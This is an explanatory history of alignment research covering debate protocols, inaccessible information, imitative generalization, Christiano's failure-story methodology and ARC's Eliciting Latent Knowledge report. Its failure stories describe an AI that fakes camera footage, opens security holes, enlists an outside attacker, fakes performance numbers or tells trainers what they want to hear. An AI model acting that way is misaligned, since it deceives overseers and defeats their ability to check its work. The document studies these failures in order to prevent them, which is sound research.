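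In *Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, the prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability of being true, not find the faulty one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this at each layer below until they reach something a person can judge.

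In the example of the hundred steps, the estimator can't locate the mistake, so it gives every step a 99 percent chance of being right. If the prover picks a step at random and says the figure is too low, it gains 0.01 if the step is one of the 99 sound ones and loses 0.99 if it is the bad one, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high". A prover that can't find its own mistake therefore gains nothing by hiding it, and its main source of reward is giving the right answer at the start.

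The honest prover has a harder time than before, because the estimator can defeat an argument by casting a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If the chance that any one subclaim is wrong is at most ε, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. Take the claim that most studies find that a drug works, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

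By the main theorem, a prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of layers, if the argument is stable, whatever the estimator does. The theorem also limits any prover's expected reward against a suitable estimator to 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error term. Developers need roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. With three layers, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

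The second half holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so when the method fails, it should reject true answers rather than accept false ones. This improves on the original game, but the method still can't tell an honest, delicate argument from an obfuscated one, which was Barnes and Christiano's original difficulty. This is an obvious problem for mathematical proofs, since one bad step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software such as Lean and using debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

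There are gaps between the theorem and a training method. The bound on the computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with every extra subclaim in a layer, so each layer can have only a few. To prove that a good estimator exists, the paper describes a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody has those, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee also applies on average, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

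### Newer experiments

Experiments of the past few years mostly test something simpler, whether a weak judge does better after hearing a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what judges believed before debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, to separate the effect of debate from what people already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve. The AI result matters for cost because Irving and colleagues had planned in 2018 to train models of human judges to settle most debates. An apparent gain on related topics was too statistically weak to count as evidence.

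Other researchers have moved debate closer to its intended use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses it to decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward during training. The judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, and with debate it also hears a critic. The paper also summarizes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four methods of supervising a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the gap widened. This is encouraging for supervising slightly stronger systems but discouraging for the much larger gaps that worried Christiano.

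### Irving and Christiano draw different lessons

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem behind obfuscated arguments years earlier, by noting that perfect play in debate might need more computing power than any debater has. Christiano wrote in the comments on *My research methodology* that the problem should have been obvious in advance, but that so many parts of the plan might have been broken that he couldn't give each the attention it deserved.

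In 2020 Christiano and Barnes responded by looking beyond debate. They thought that a model reaches some conclusions through step-by-step reasoning and others through patterns it has learned from data, much as an experienced physicist senses which approach to a problem will get messy. Debate can check the first kind of conclusion, at least when the argument is short or sturdy. But they believed that many important decisions rest on long, fragile arguments, and that researchers needed some way to trust what models learn from data.

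Irving kept working on the rules of debate. Christiano's remark that Irving wanted something good enough in practice was about the gaps in amplification, so it doesn't tell us what Irving thought of obfuscated arguments. Still, it fits what each man did next. A search for the worst case ends when somebody finds a convincing failure, but someone looking for a workable method can try to fix that failure.

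Irving later worked at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. DeepMind and AISI researchers did most of the prover-estimator work together. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team, which included Pfau, organized its research on debate around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team broke the overall claim into smaller problems that different people could work on at the same time, some with proofs and some with experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their paper that the safety case for debate still has many holes, including systematic errors in human judgment.

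In 2026 Irving and other AISI researchers founded Resolution with members of Timaeus, a group that studies how networks learn. Resolution's founders want good reason, before training a system, to expect it to be safe, which is closer to Christiano's demand than "good enough in practice" suggests. They aim to guarantee that a training method such as debate will reduce the risk of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and training and some assumptions about how training works. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks themselves. They also say debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe outcomes that exist in theory, a worry Irving and colleagues raised in 2018.

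The founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many together. They gave no odds, but as an illustration, five independent approaches with a 10 percent chance each would have about a 41 percent chance of producing at least one success. Approaches to the same problem, however, tend to fail for related reasons. Irving remains more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In their August 2026 debate, written up for the forum LessWrong by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

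## The move to worst-case theory in 2020 and 2021

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could hide a mistake where nobody could find it. Six months earlier, in *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) had described another obstacle to debate and amplification. A model could know useful things that its trainers had no way to check, even if every debater and assistant were honest.

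### Knowledge that nobody can check

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train it easily, because they can wait for Alice to speak and compare her words with the prediction. To predict her well, the model probably has to infer something about what she is thinking, but nobody can look up her thoughts to correct the model's account of them. Christiano calls what Alice will say *accessible* information and what she is thinking *inaccessible*.

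Christiano defined information as accessible if people can check it themselves using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies some accessible facts would supply it too. For instance, a model that forecasts the next day by simulating physics might forecast the next year just by running for longer. Christiano didn't know whether this would work for forecasts that far ahead. He thought it unlikely that a model of Alice's speech would start describing her thoughts in words people understand, because this takes extra machinery that predicting her speech doesn't need.

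*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives an example of how useful such a model can be. In a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics, people record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. They can then tell where Mars will be next month without having learned anything about gravity.

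Developers could ask the first model about Alice's thoughts anyway, and reward answers that sound plausible and fit together. A model could score well by putting its knowledge of Alice into words, or by working out which answer will most please the trainers and giving that. Christiano worried that the second kind of model may be simpler, since it only has to swap one question for another that it can already handle. It will also score better if the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to the trainers. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, he said that models of this kind now seemed to him a larger part of the long-term problem than he had imagined.

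People can't do without the knowledge either. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by running experiments on quantities it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because its experiments would measure neither maintainability nor goodwill. People who let AI systems act only on checkable facts would lose to AI systems that act on everything they know. The contest would be uneven because people need one particular thing to be accessible, whether a plan is good for them, while an AI system becomes dangerous if any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible.

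### Why assistants can't supply it

Amplification and debate help people with work that divides into parts. A hundred assistants can count the heads in a million coin tosses, because each one can count the heads in ten thousand tosses and report the total. Learning how the world works may not divide this way.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave the argument as a story. An AI watches many videos, and gradient descent searches through possible models of physics until it finds one that predicts them well. That model also predicts things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer in the scene. These predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. The search for the model used far more computation than the finished AI can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complicated to store in the AI's weights. So an assistant or a debater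 could not reach the same knowledge through a series of smaller questions.

The developers can refuse to use the model, but then they lose to competitors who use it. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside anyone's view take over the cameras and produce a convincing picture of success. The assistants can't warn anyone, because they have no access to the forecasts that would reveal the takeover.

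Christiano concluded in 2020 that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own for arbitrarily capable systems. He still called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on inaccessible information. The story shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on how foreign a network's knowledge will be to people. In the 2021 session, Christiano listed this question among the main disagreements between alignment researchers, some of whom expect that people will be able, with some effort, to follow what AI systems are doing.

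### Imitative generalization

A month after describing the problem, Christiano proposed a fix called "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The method searches for knowledge that humans can use to predict the data well, rather than for an opaque model that predicts it.

Her example is a group of people who have to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. They have a set of correctly labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the set they need to label are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled set as well as a rule about large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. A person would immediately favour the second rule, but nothing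 in the network's design makes it do so.

Let z stand for a written guide to the breeds. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible different guides are, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.
2. People look at a photograph together with a guide and judge how likely each label would be if the guide were right. A second model learns to imitate these judgments.
3. A search looks for the guide with the best total score. People keep judging the new guides that it turns up, so that both models stay accurate.
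4. People use the winning guide to label some of the new photographs, and a third model learns to do the rest as they would.

The total score in the third step is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the guide, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.

Suppose people find the guide about fluffy dogs 1,000 times as plausible as the guide about snow. If both fit the labelled photographs equally well, the fluffy-dog guide scores higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. Strong evidence can still overturn this. If the snow guide gave each correct label a probability of 95 percent and the fluffy-dog guide gave it 90 percent, the snow guide would gain about 0.054 per photograph and take the lead after 128 photographs. A person would make the same calculation if they started from their own beliefs and updated them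 on every photograph.

The three models only imitate people on the kinds of cases they were trained on. People use the guide to generalize from snow to grass. In Christiano's camera example, the guide would be an account of the world that lets a person predict the next frame of a video. He hoped the same account would also let them tell whether someone was tampering with the camera.

Nobody knew what such a guide should look like. A text might take a person an impractically long time to read, though amplification or debate could help. Gradient descent also can't improve a text the way it improves a model's weights. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubted, for example, that written instructions could help people much in working out how proteins fold.

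Her alternative was a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could use notes like these to label photographs, while with only a text guide they would have to work through the picture pixel by pixel. But a note describing the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs just as well. Someone would have to notice that this "husky detector" responds to snow and not to ears, tail or fur.

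Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, calls it an understatement to say that some details still needed work.

Christiano also found a case that the basic version can't handle. Suppose the best model of the world describes it in atoms and can predict the next video frame directly from them. A guide that lets people predict the video must include all the atoms. Adding a chapter on which atoms make up a person or a camera would lower the first term of the formula, because a longer guide is less plausible, and leave the sum unchanged, because the chapter wouldn't improve any predictions. The search therefore leaves the chapter out, and people could predict every pixel without learning whether the camera shows what is really there. This mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones became the central difficulty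 in ARC's first big report.

### Proposing a method, then telling a story of its failure

Christiano checked this story too and found that it contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a scene that includes the computer. But the failure it described can also arise if the model uses concepts that are simpler than ours or foreign to us, instead of simulating atoms. The revised story passed the check.

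*My research methodology*, which he published on 22 March 2021, describes this back-and-forth as his way of working. He proposes an algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment or needs too many resources to be competitive. If he finds one, he repairs the algorithm or drops it. If he can't, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, because failures are easier to see in a precise proposal. An algorithm that he could specify completely without finding a failure would be ready to build.

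When every algorithm he can think of has failed, he goes back to the stories and looks for contradictions with known facts. Sometimes he then adds an explicit assumption about the world and drops the stories that violate it. If the stories hold up, he tries to combine them into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He would count this as a second kind of success, since it would show what extra facts about the world any working method has to rely on.

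The stories don't have to be likely. For human feedback, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts video of the results of its plans and picks the plans whose video people rate highest. The AI understands the world better than the people do. It sets up configuration files so that they open a security hole, sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and uses the access to make the cameras show a fictional outcome that looks better than anything it could really achieve. He thought this sort of thing was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and that was enough for him to look for another algorithm.

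An algorithm that passed would still have no guarantee of safety, and Christiano didn't expect a proof. At best he hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried to find a failure story and couldn't. A great deal of practical work would follow, such as measuring whether the aligned version cost 1 percent more than the ordinary one or a hundred times more. He expected this work to take far more money and effort than the theory, even if the theory went very well.

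Christiano gave several reasons why this demanding standard might be easier to work with than it sounds. Researchers can reject ideas quickly on paper. They can also work with simple or extreme cases that are easy to reason about, because the algorithm has to handle those too. And a method that works across a very wide range of stories doesn't depend on guessing correctly what future AI will look like or when it will arrive. Christiano was unsure about the timing. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would make most human work much faster within ten years, about 25 percent within twenty years and 50 percent within forty. Given progress since then, the middle of that range looks slow.

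Writing down failures in detail had already helped Christiano once. When asked about his biggest mistake in the 2021 session, he said that between 2012 and 2014 he had dismissed training AI to imitate people because it felt like cheating, and had given up on machine-learning approaches. He recognized the mistake only when he tried to write up carefully why those approaches were doomed.

### Objections to the method

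Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm would be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He put the chance that it was possible at 50 percent, an estimate he said came largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier the project had seemed nearly hopeless to him, but since then he had found one workable idea after another. He thought that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, and he thought alignment might do the same.

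He saw that, unlike most problems in those fields, his had no exact statement, because nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. He compared this to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, asked why the comparison with cryptography hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's security analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists could easily describe attacks on real systems before anyone built them, and the systems were insecure mainly because people had other priorities. He also thought alignment might be a different kind of problem, since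 its main aim is to avoid creating an adversary.

This last point matters most for his odds. A cryptographer has to assume a clever attacker exists, but AI researchers won't have to outwit an AI with harmful aims if their training method never produces one. This helps only if they can find such a method, which is in dispute.

Other critics objected that real neural networks don't simulate atoms or derive conclusions from a list of axioms, as the networks in his stories do. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful networks to do many things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and he doubted that a method that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking. A large, messy network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, such as one easily read neuron, but less likely to be understandable in every part.

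This argument works well against the hope that complexity will make networks safer, but less well against the possibility that ordinary training favours honest networks for reasons nobody has identified yet. Christiano wanted experiments to continue alongside the theory partly because they might turn up facts that make alignment easier.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "strange"

The first version of *My research methodology* described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that researchers should be able to avoid whatever the facts about neural networks turned out to be. Yudkowsky called this wording bizarre, because he thought he and Christiano agreed that a system optimized for nearly any goal would be egregiously misaligned by default. He imagined someone at DeepMind who was new to the subject trusting Christiano's moderate tone and concluding that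 a model goes badly wrong only if somebody adds unusual extra code. Yudkowsky thought that training a giant model to produce outputs that people rate highly would be enough to cause the failure, and that nobody could yet write the code to prevent it.

Christiano changed the wording because Yudkowsky was the second reader to find it misleading, though Christiano still felt fine about what he had written. By "strange" he had meant preventable. In software, for example, he would call it strange and extreme if opening a malicious compressed file made a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. He would expect correct code to prevent this, even though software tends to be insecure unless people take great care. He also rejected Yudkowsky's inference from what happens when someone optimizes for almost anything to what happens when developers try to build useful AI.

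Another commenter defended Christiano by pointing out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could keep winning money by betting that real bridges will stay up on the day they open. Yudkowsky answered that this "kiiiinda relies on literally anybody anywhere" being able to sketch a bridge that stands.

Later events support Yudkowsky on the narrow point, since the commercially trained models described in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* became broadly misaligned without any special code. Those cases don't settle the wider disagreement about how far developers could rely on ordinary precautions, because researchers noticed the misalignment.

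Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about theory than about "winging it". He thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that improvised methods would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. He expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment research, and to have longer to do it than Yudkowsky expected. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human work obsolete, and that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Developers with a few years could notice failures and try to fix them, but with only a month they would need a method that already works.

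Christiano had a reason to doubt improvisation, which he illustrated to Filan with an AI that cares only about its next performance review. If it fakes some numbers and the developers find out a week later, they can judge it on the following month as well. This fixes the problem, as does each further extension of the review period, but the failures that remain would take longer to discover than any people have seen. The last one could be a deception that people never get the chance to correct. Each repair also gives the developers another example of success, while someone who warns about the last failure has no example to show them.

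### The odds he gave in 2021

Christiano gave more numbers in this period than at any time before it. They refer to different events.

| Date | What the number refers to | Figure | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment | 25–50% | *My research methodology* |
| March 2021 | No big theoretical insight is coming, and only experimental work matters | about 50% | *My research methodology* |
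| March 2021 | Share of the total alignment risk removed by his greater optimism about new alignment techniques | 25–50% | *My research methodology*, comments |
| April–May 2021 | Someone can develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work for powerful systems | about 50% | Christiano, question session |
| December 2021 | How much worse failure to align AI makes the future, in expectation | 10–20% | Filan |

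The first figure is surprisingly high beside his 50 percent chance that the task is possible. Together, the two imply that if a worst-case method exists, researchers have at least an even chance of finding it. Christiano knew that few people around him agreed. He summed up their view as "Uh, sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen", though they were still excited for him to try. By late 2026 nobody had produced an algorithm that met his standard. This fits their doubts, but it isn't much evidence against his numbers, since he had given failure at least even odds.

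The last figure is an average over all outcomes, so it should already include whatever help he expected from new techniques. If that help removes a quarter to a half of the risk, the loss without it would be between 13 and 40 percent. Christiano never made this calculation, which roughly combines guesses from different conversations. It still shows why he was "very excited to gamble" on a project he thought would probably fail, since a one in four chance of a large reduction in a risk this size is worth far more than the salaries of a few researchers.

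However, the calculation depends on the first figure, which has the weakest support. Christiano admitted that it would be crazy to be confident based on such intuitions, and he named feasibility as one of the biggest concerns about his method. In 2021, someone asked him how many more ideas researchers needed, each as big as inverse reinforcement learning, before they could reliably build safe human-level AI. His median was somewhere between ten and twenty, but he also put significant probability on zero and on very high numbers. He could therefore hardly rule out either that the known methods would be enough or that a small group had no hope of finishing.

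He also told Filan that misalignment made up about half of the total risk in the early transition from human to machine thinking. The rest included AI systems that help to start a war, and AI systems that manipulate people with better arguments than anyone has faced before, so that humanity settles on goals it would once have considered a mistake. Even a perfect alignment method would leave much of this remaining risk in place.

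### Why he left OpenAI

A simple account of these events is that Christiano found that amplification and debate couldn't reach inaccessible information, decided that alignment was harder than he had thought, and left OpenAI to look for something better. The dates are consistent with this account, since he described the obstacle in June 2020, explained the worst-case method in March 2021 and announced ARC five weeks later.

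In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano told Shah that his reason for returning to theory was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. Dai asked why Christiano had written in June 2020 that he wasn't becoming more pessimistic about amplification or alignment, only a month before publishing a quite different algorithm. Christiano replied that he had discussed the same kinds of hard cases a year and a half earlier, and that *Inaccessible Information* was meant to explain them more clearly.

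His earlier record supports him. By early 2018 he already thought that amplification needed fundamental extra ingredients, yet he stayed at OpenAI for about three more years. If that judgment had been enough to make him return to theory, he would have left sooner. He had also grown more hopeful about the worst-case problem over the previous decade, and he saw imitative generalization as a plausible answer to amplification's biggest remaining gap.

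The question session took place on 30 April and 1 May 2021, only days after Christiano announced ARC. He said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical issues, which he had always expected to go back to. He thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for this work. He would probably have moved earlier, but Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team.

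Christiano had stayed at OpenAI so long mainly because he wanted to help set up a team that applies the best available methods to the most advanced models. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because people did a poor job at the critical moment, even if the problem wasn't extremely hard, and he considered such teams the best protection against that. By 2021 the team existed and Jan Leike had taken over as its leader, so Christiano could leave without ending the work. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do that work.

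Another reason he left was that many of the colleagues he talked to at OpenAI had left around the same time, which made it less useful to stay and more useful to talk with people outside the company. Their departures had already unsettled OpenAI's safety work, and he thought it was an unusually good time to change his own team's leadership too. He added that this last reason might have been a rationalization.

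He did become more pessimistic in this period about how people respond to new dangers. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, he had seen a moderate chance that societies would respond exceptionally well to a problem that was doing enormous harm and had everyone's attention. He told Filan that the actual response was at about the 25th percentile of what he had expected, and that he had raised his estimate of disasters that unfold slowly while many people raise the alarm. This makes it less likely that governments will pause AI or make everyone use an expensive method, which gives some support to his demand that safe methods be cheap. He never offered this pessimism as a reason for leaving OpenAI.

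So his judgments about difficulty explain what he chose to work on better than when he left. He had believed for years that people needed some way to access knowledge that models learn from data, and he thought few others were using his approach to look for one. The timing had more to do with his job and colleagues.

### ARC's first plans

*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) described ARC as a new non-profit focused on intent alignment. In the question session that week, Christiano said he hoped to hire perhaps two researchers that year and, if things went well, to double the staff every one or two years. The first hires would probably join him on theory, but if a period of working on theory alone persuaded him that it was less promising than he thought, he would make his first hires in another area.

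ARC's theoretical work initially had a practical aim. Paul Christiano wanted ideas, or ideally a complete algorithm, that would work well in practice, that AI companies could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better prepared for later systems. If he found a good one, he planned to publish it, talk to people at the companies, help them build it, and advise those pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. He thought that even if the companies refused to adopt it, the alignment community would be better off with a proposal that its members agreed to promote.

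He also narrowed the problem by starting with cases in which no single decision by an AI could do serious harm. He explained to Filan that in such cases developers can keep retraining the system while it works, so a mistake in an unfamiliar situation does limited damage and can be used in the next round of training. This removes much of the worry about how a system behaves in situations that its training didn't cover, but the retraining works only if the developers can tell good results from bad ones. He left sudden catastrophes for later.

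## The eliciting latent knowledge problem

ARC's first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), addresses cases where developers can't tell good results from bad ones. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers can't check. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Knowledge is latent if a model uses it in its calculations but doesn't show it in its output.

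### The diamond vault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machines well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. A model called the *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People rate the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search program then looks for the actions whose forecast this second model rates highest.

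Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the forecast. A plan that stops the thief looks good, but so does one that lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or one that feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would make these tricks harder, but the researchers didn't want to depend on them because a good enough planner might fool every camera, and the owner would be in an arms race with their own security system. Refusing all plans that nobody understands would avoid the danger, but it might not be competitive.

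The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast correctly that the camera would show a diamond after the thief had carried it off. The researchers therefore attach a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner can ask whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

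The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can spot any tampering, and ask them what happened in each clip. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these answers will also be honest about plans that people can't follow.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To see how this could fail, the researchers assumed that the predictor works as a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by arrows. Each variable stands for a fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a particular wire. The arrows show which facts influence which others, and how strongly. Inference means using the observed facts to calculate the probabilities of all the rest.

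The person watching the video also has a Bayes net, with fewer and different variables. Suppose this person thinks that thieves succeed in one break-in out of ten, and that one successful thief in a thousand fakes the video perfectly. After a break-in, the video still shows the diamond. Either the thief failed, which had a probability of 0.9, or the thief succeeded and faked the video, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The person concludes the chance of a theft is 0.0001 / 0.9001, or about one in 9,000. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary thieves but goes badly wrong if the search program picked the plan because it fakes the video.

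A reporter could answer the owner's question in two ways:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching value.
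- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them.

When a plan fakes the video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is almost certainly safe. Both reporters give the same answers on the easy clips, where people reach the right conclusion.

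No real network works exactly like a Bayes net, but the researchers expected real networks to do at least some of their reasoning in a similar way. They didn't think messier reasoning would make honest reporters easier to train. They also counted a training method as failing only if the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong and the model has the latent knowledge to answer correctly. Swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case of theft, but slowly replacing its atoms with other carbon atoms over many years is not.

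ELK covers only what a model knows, so solving it would not guarantee that the model knows enough. *Is ELK enough?*, which describes joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond. With some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would answer "yes" to the owner's question wherever the diamond was.

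### Ten thousand labelled clips

Suppose people watch 10,000 clips and mark each one "safe" or "stolen". A reporter scores a point whenever its answer matches the person's.

| People's labels | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 wrong because the video misled people | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 100 wrong because people pressed the wrong button at random | 9,900 | 9,900 |

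If all the labels are correct, both reporters get perfect scores, so gradient descent doesn't favor either one. If the video misleads people in 1 percent of clips, the human simulator predicts their mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator loses a point on each of those clips for giving the true answer. More clips of the same kind would widen the gap. Random labeling errors lower both scores equally, since neither reporter can predict them.

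Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) applies the same argument to a chatbot that learns from lists of right and wrong answers. If the trainers get one answer wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits every example, but "say what the questioner believes" still does.

Developers would therefore need labels with almost no systematic mistakes. If the video misleads people in one clip out of 10,000, the chance that a set of 10,000 clips contains no such mistake is only about 37 percent. At one clip in 100,000 it is about 90 percent. If the reporter needed a billion clips, people could afford an error rate of only about one in a billion. The researchers thought that enough care might achieve even this, and they suggested several ways to help:

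- count an answer as wrong only if a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative;
- train an AI critic to point out how the person could be mistaken, and leave out clips that people then feel unsure about;
- look for the few clips with an unusually strong influence on the reporter, and relabel them or throw them out.

Yudkowsky had earlier described essentially the same confusion between a fact and a person's judgment of it, and seems to have considered mistakes in the data the main obstacle for very powerful systems. ARC considered them secondary, because the reporters do equally well in training even with perfect labels. Which reporter training produces then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to produce one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well. If researchers could find a method whose bias favours the direct translator, it would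 also tolerate a small number of mistakes.

### Better labels, and why they fall short

Developers can try to break the tie by collecting clips on which the human simulator would be wrong. The researchers considered three ways to do this.

A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the clips herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits one of them. If observers always check three flaws at random, they check the right one only 3 percent of the time. Otherwise they find nothing and decide that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates observers will therefore get many of these clips wrong, while the direct translator gets them right whenever the predictor has noticed the trick.

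But the operator can use only ideas that people already have. Another reporter could check for all 100 flaws, as an observer with endless patience would, and score as well as the direct translator on every clip the operator makes. However, it would miss a plan that relies on something no person knows. The researchers' example is an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. They still call this reporter a human simulator because it reasons only with human concepts.

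Developers could respond by teaching people more. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and the operator could use this new knowledge to build tricks. Christiano and colleagues assumed the best case for amplification and debate, the methods Christiano had worked on most. They supposed that both work as intended, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and report their findings honestly.

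Their counterexample is that science may need more computing than gradient descent to reach the same facts. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge, whereas science improves human knowledge through steps that people understand. The researchers imagined a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beside a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that explains could well need much more computing to train. An aligned system has to be competitive, so the assistants can't use much more computing than the predictor, and they may reach that limit before they learn the fact that a tampering plan exploits. The researchers had no proof of this, and they left open the possibility that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

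The third strategy was imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge that lets people predict the data well themselves. If it worked, people would adopt the best Bayes net that could be found within the budget and could label clips that would otherwise fool any scientist. But the best net for predicting video may not contain any variable for a diamond or a robber. Christiano had found the same problem with a guide that described the world in terms of atoms. People could use it to predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

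The researchers still thought they could make progress. They compared the problem to aliens giving people code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the laws of physics from scratch might take people tens of thousands of years. With the code, they could watch the simulation run and match its parts to familiar things, and the right match might be obvious. The researchers guessed that this could take as little as a few years. They wanted to describe how people would recognize the right match for any neural net they might receive, because a clear enough description could become a loss for training the reporter.

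### Ontology identification

*Ontology identification* means finding how the concepts in a model's picture of the world correspond to human concepts. The first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls learning this correspondence the core difficulty. Researchers at MIRI had worked on this problem for years, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the MIRI researchers deserved significant credit. ARC's version is narrower because it asks only for clear answers to plain questions, and it concerns models trained by gradient descent.

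A model's concepts might be more detailed than ours, as when it describes a room in terms of atoms rather than tables and chairs. The researchers used this case in most of their examples, though they didn't think a mismatch in basic physics was very likely. A model's concepts might also be broader than ours. It could forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual person wants. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which people have no words for the model's concepts. In 2021 researchers could recognize some of the structures inside large language models, but much of the calculation remained obscure. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become harder to understand as they improved.

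The same difficulty arises for researchers who try to read a network's knowledge directly from its weights. If one neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, they can look at that neuron. In the hard cases, the presence of the diamond is a complicated function of many neurons, and researchers can find patterns that match what they hope to see. They then need a test that separates a real reading from an invented one, and a complete test of that kind would plausibly solve ELK.

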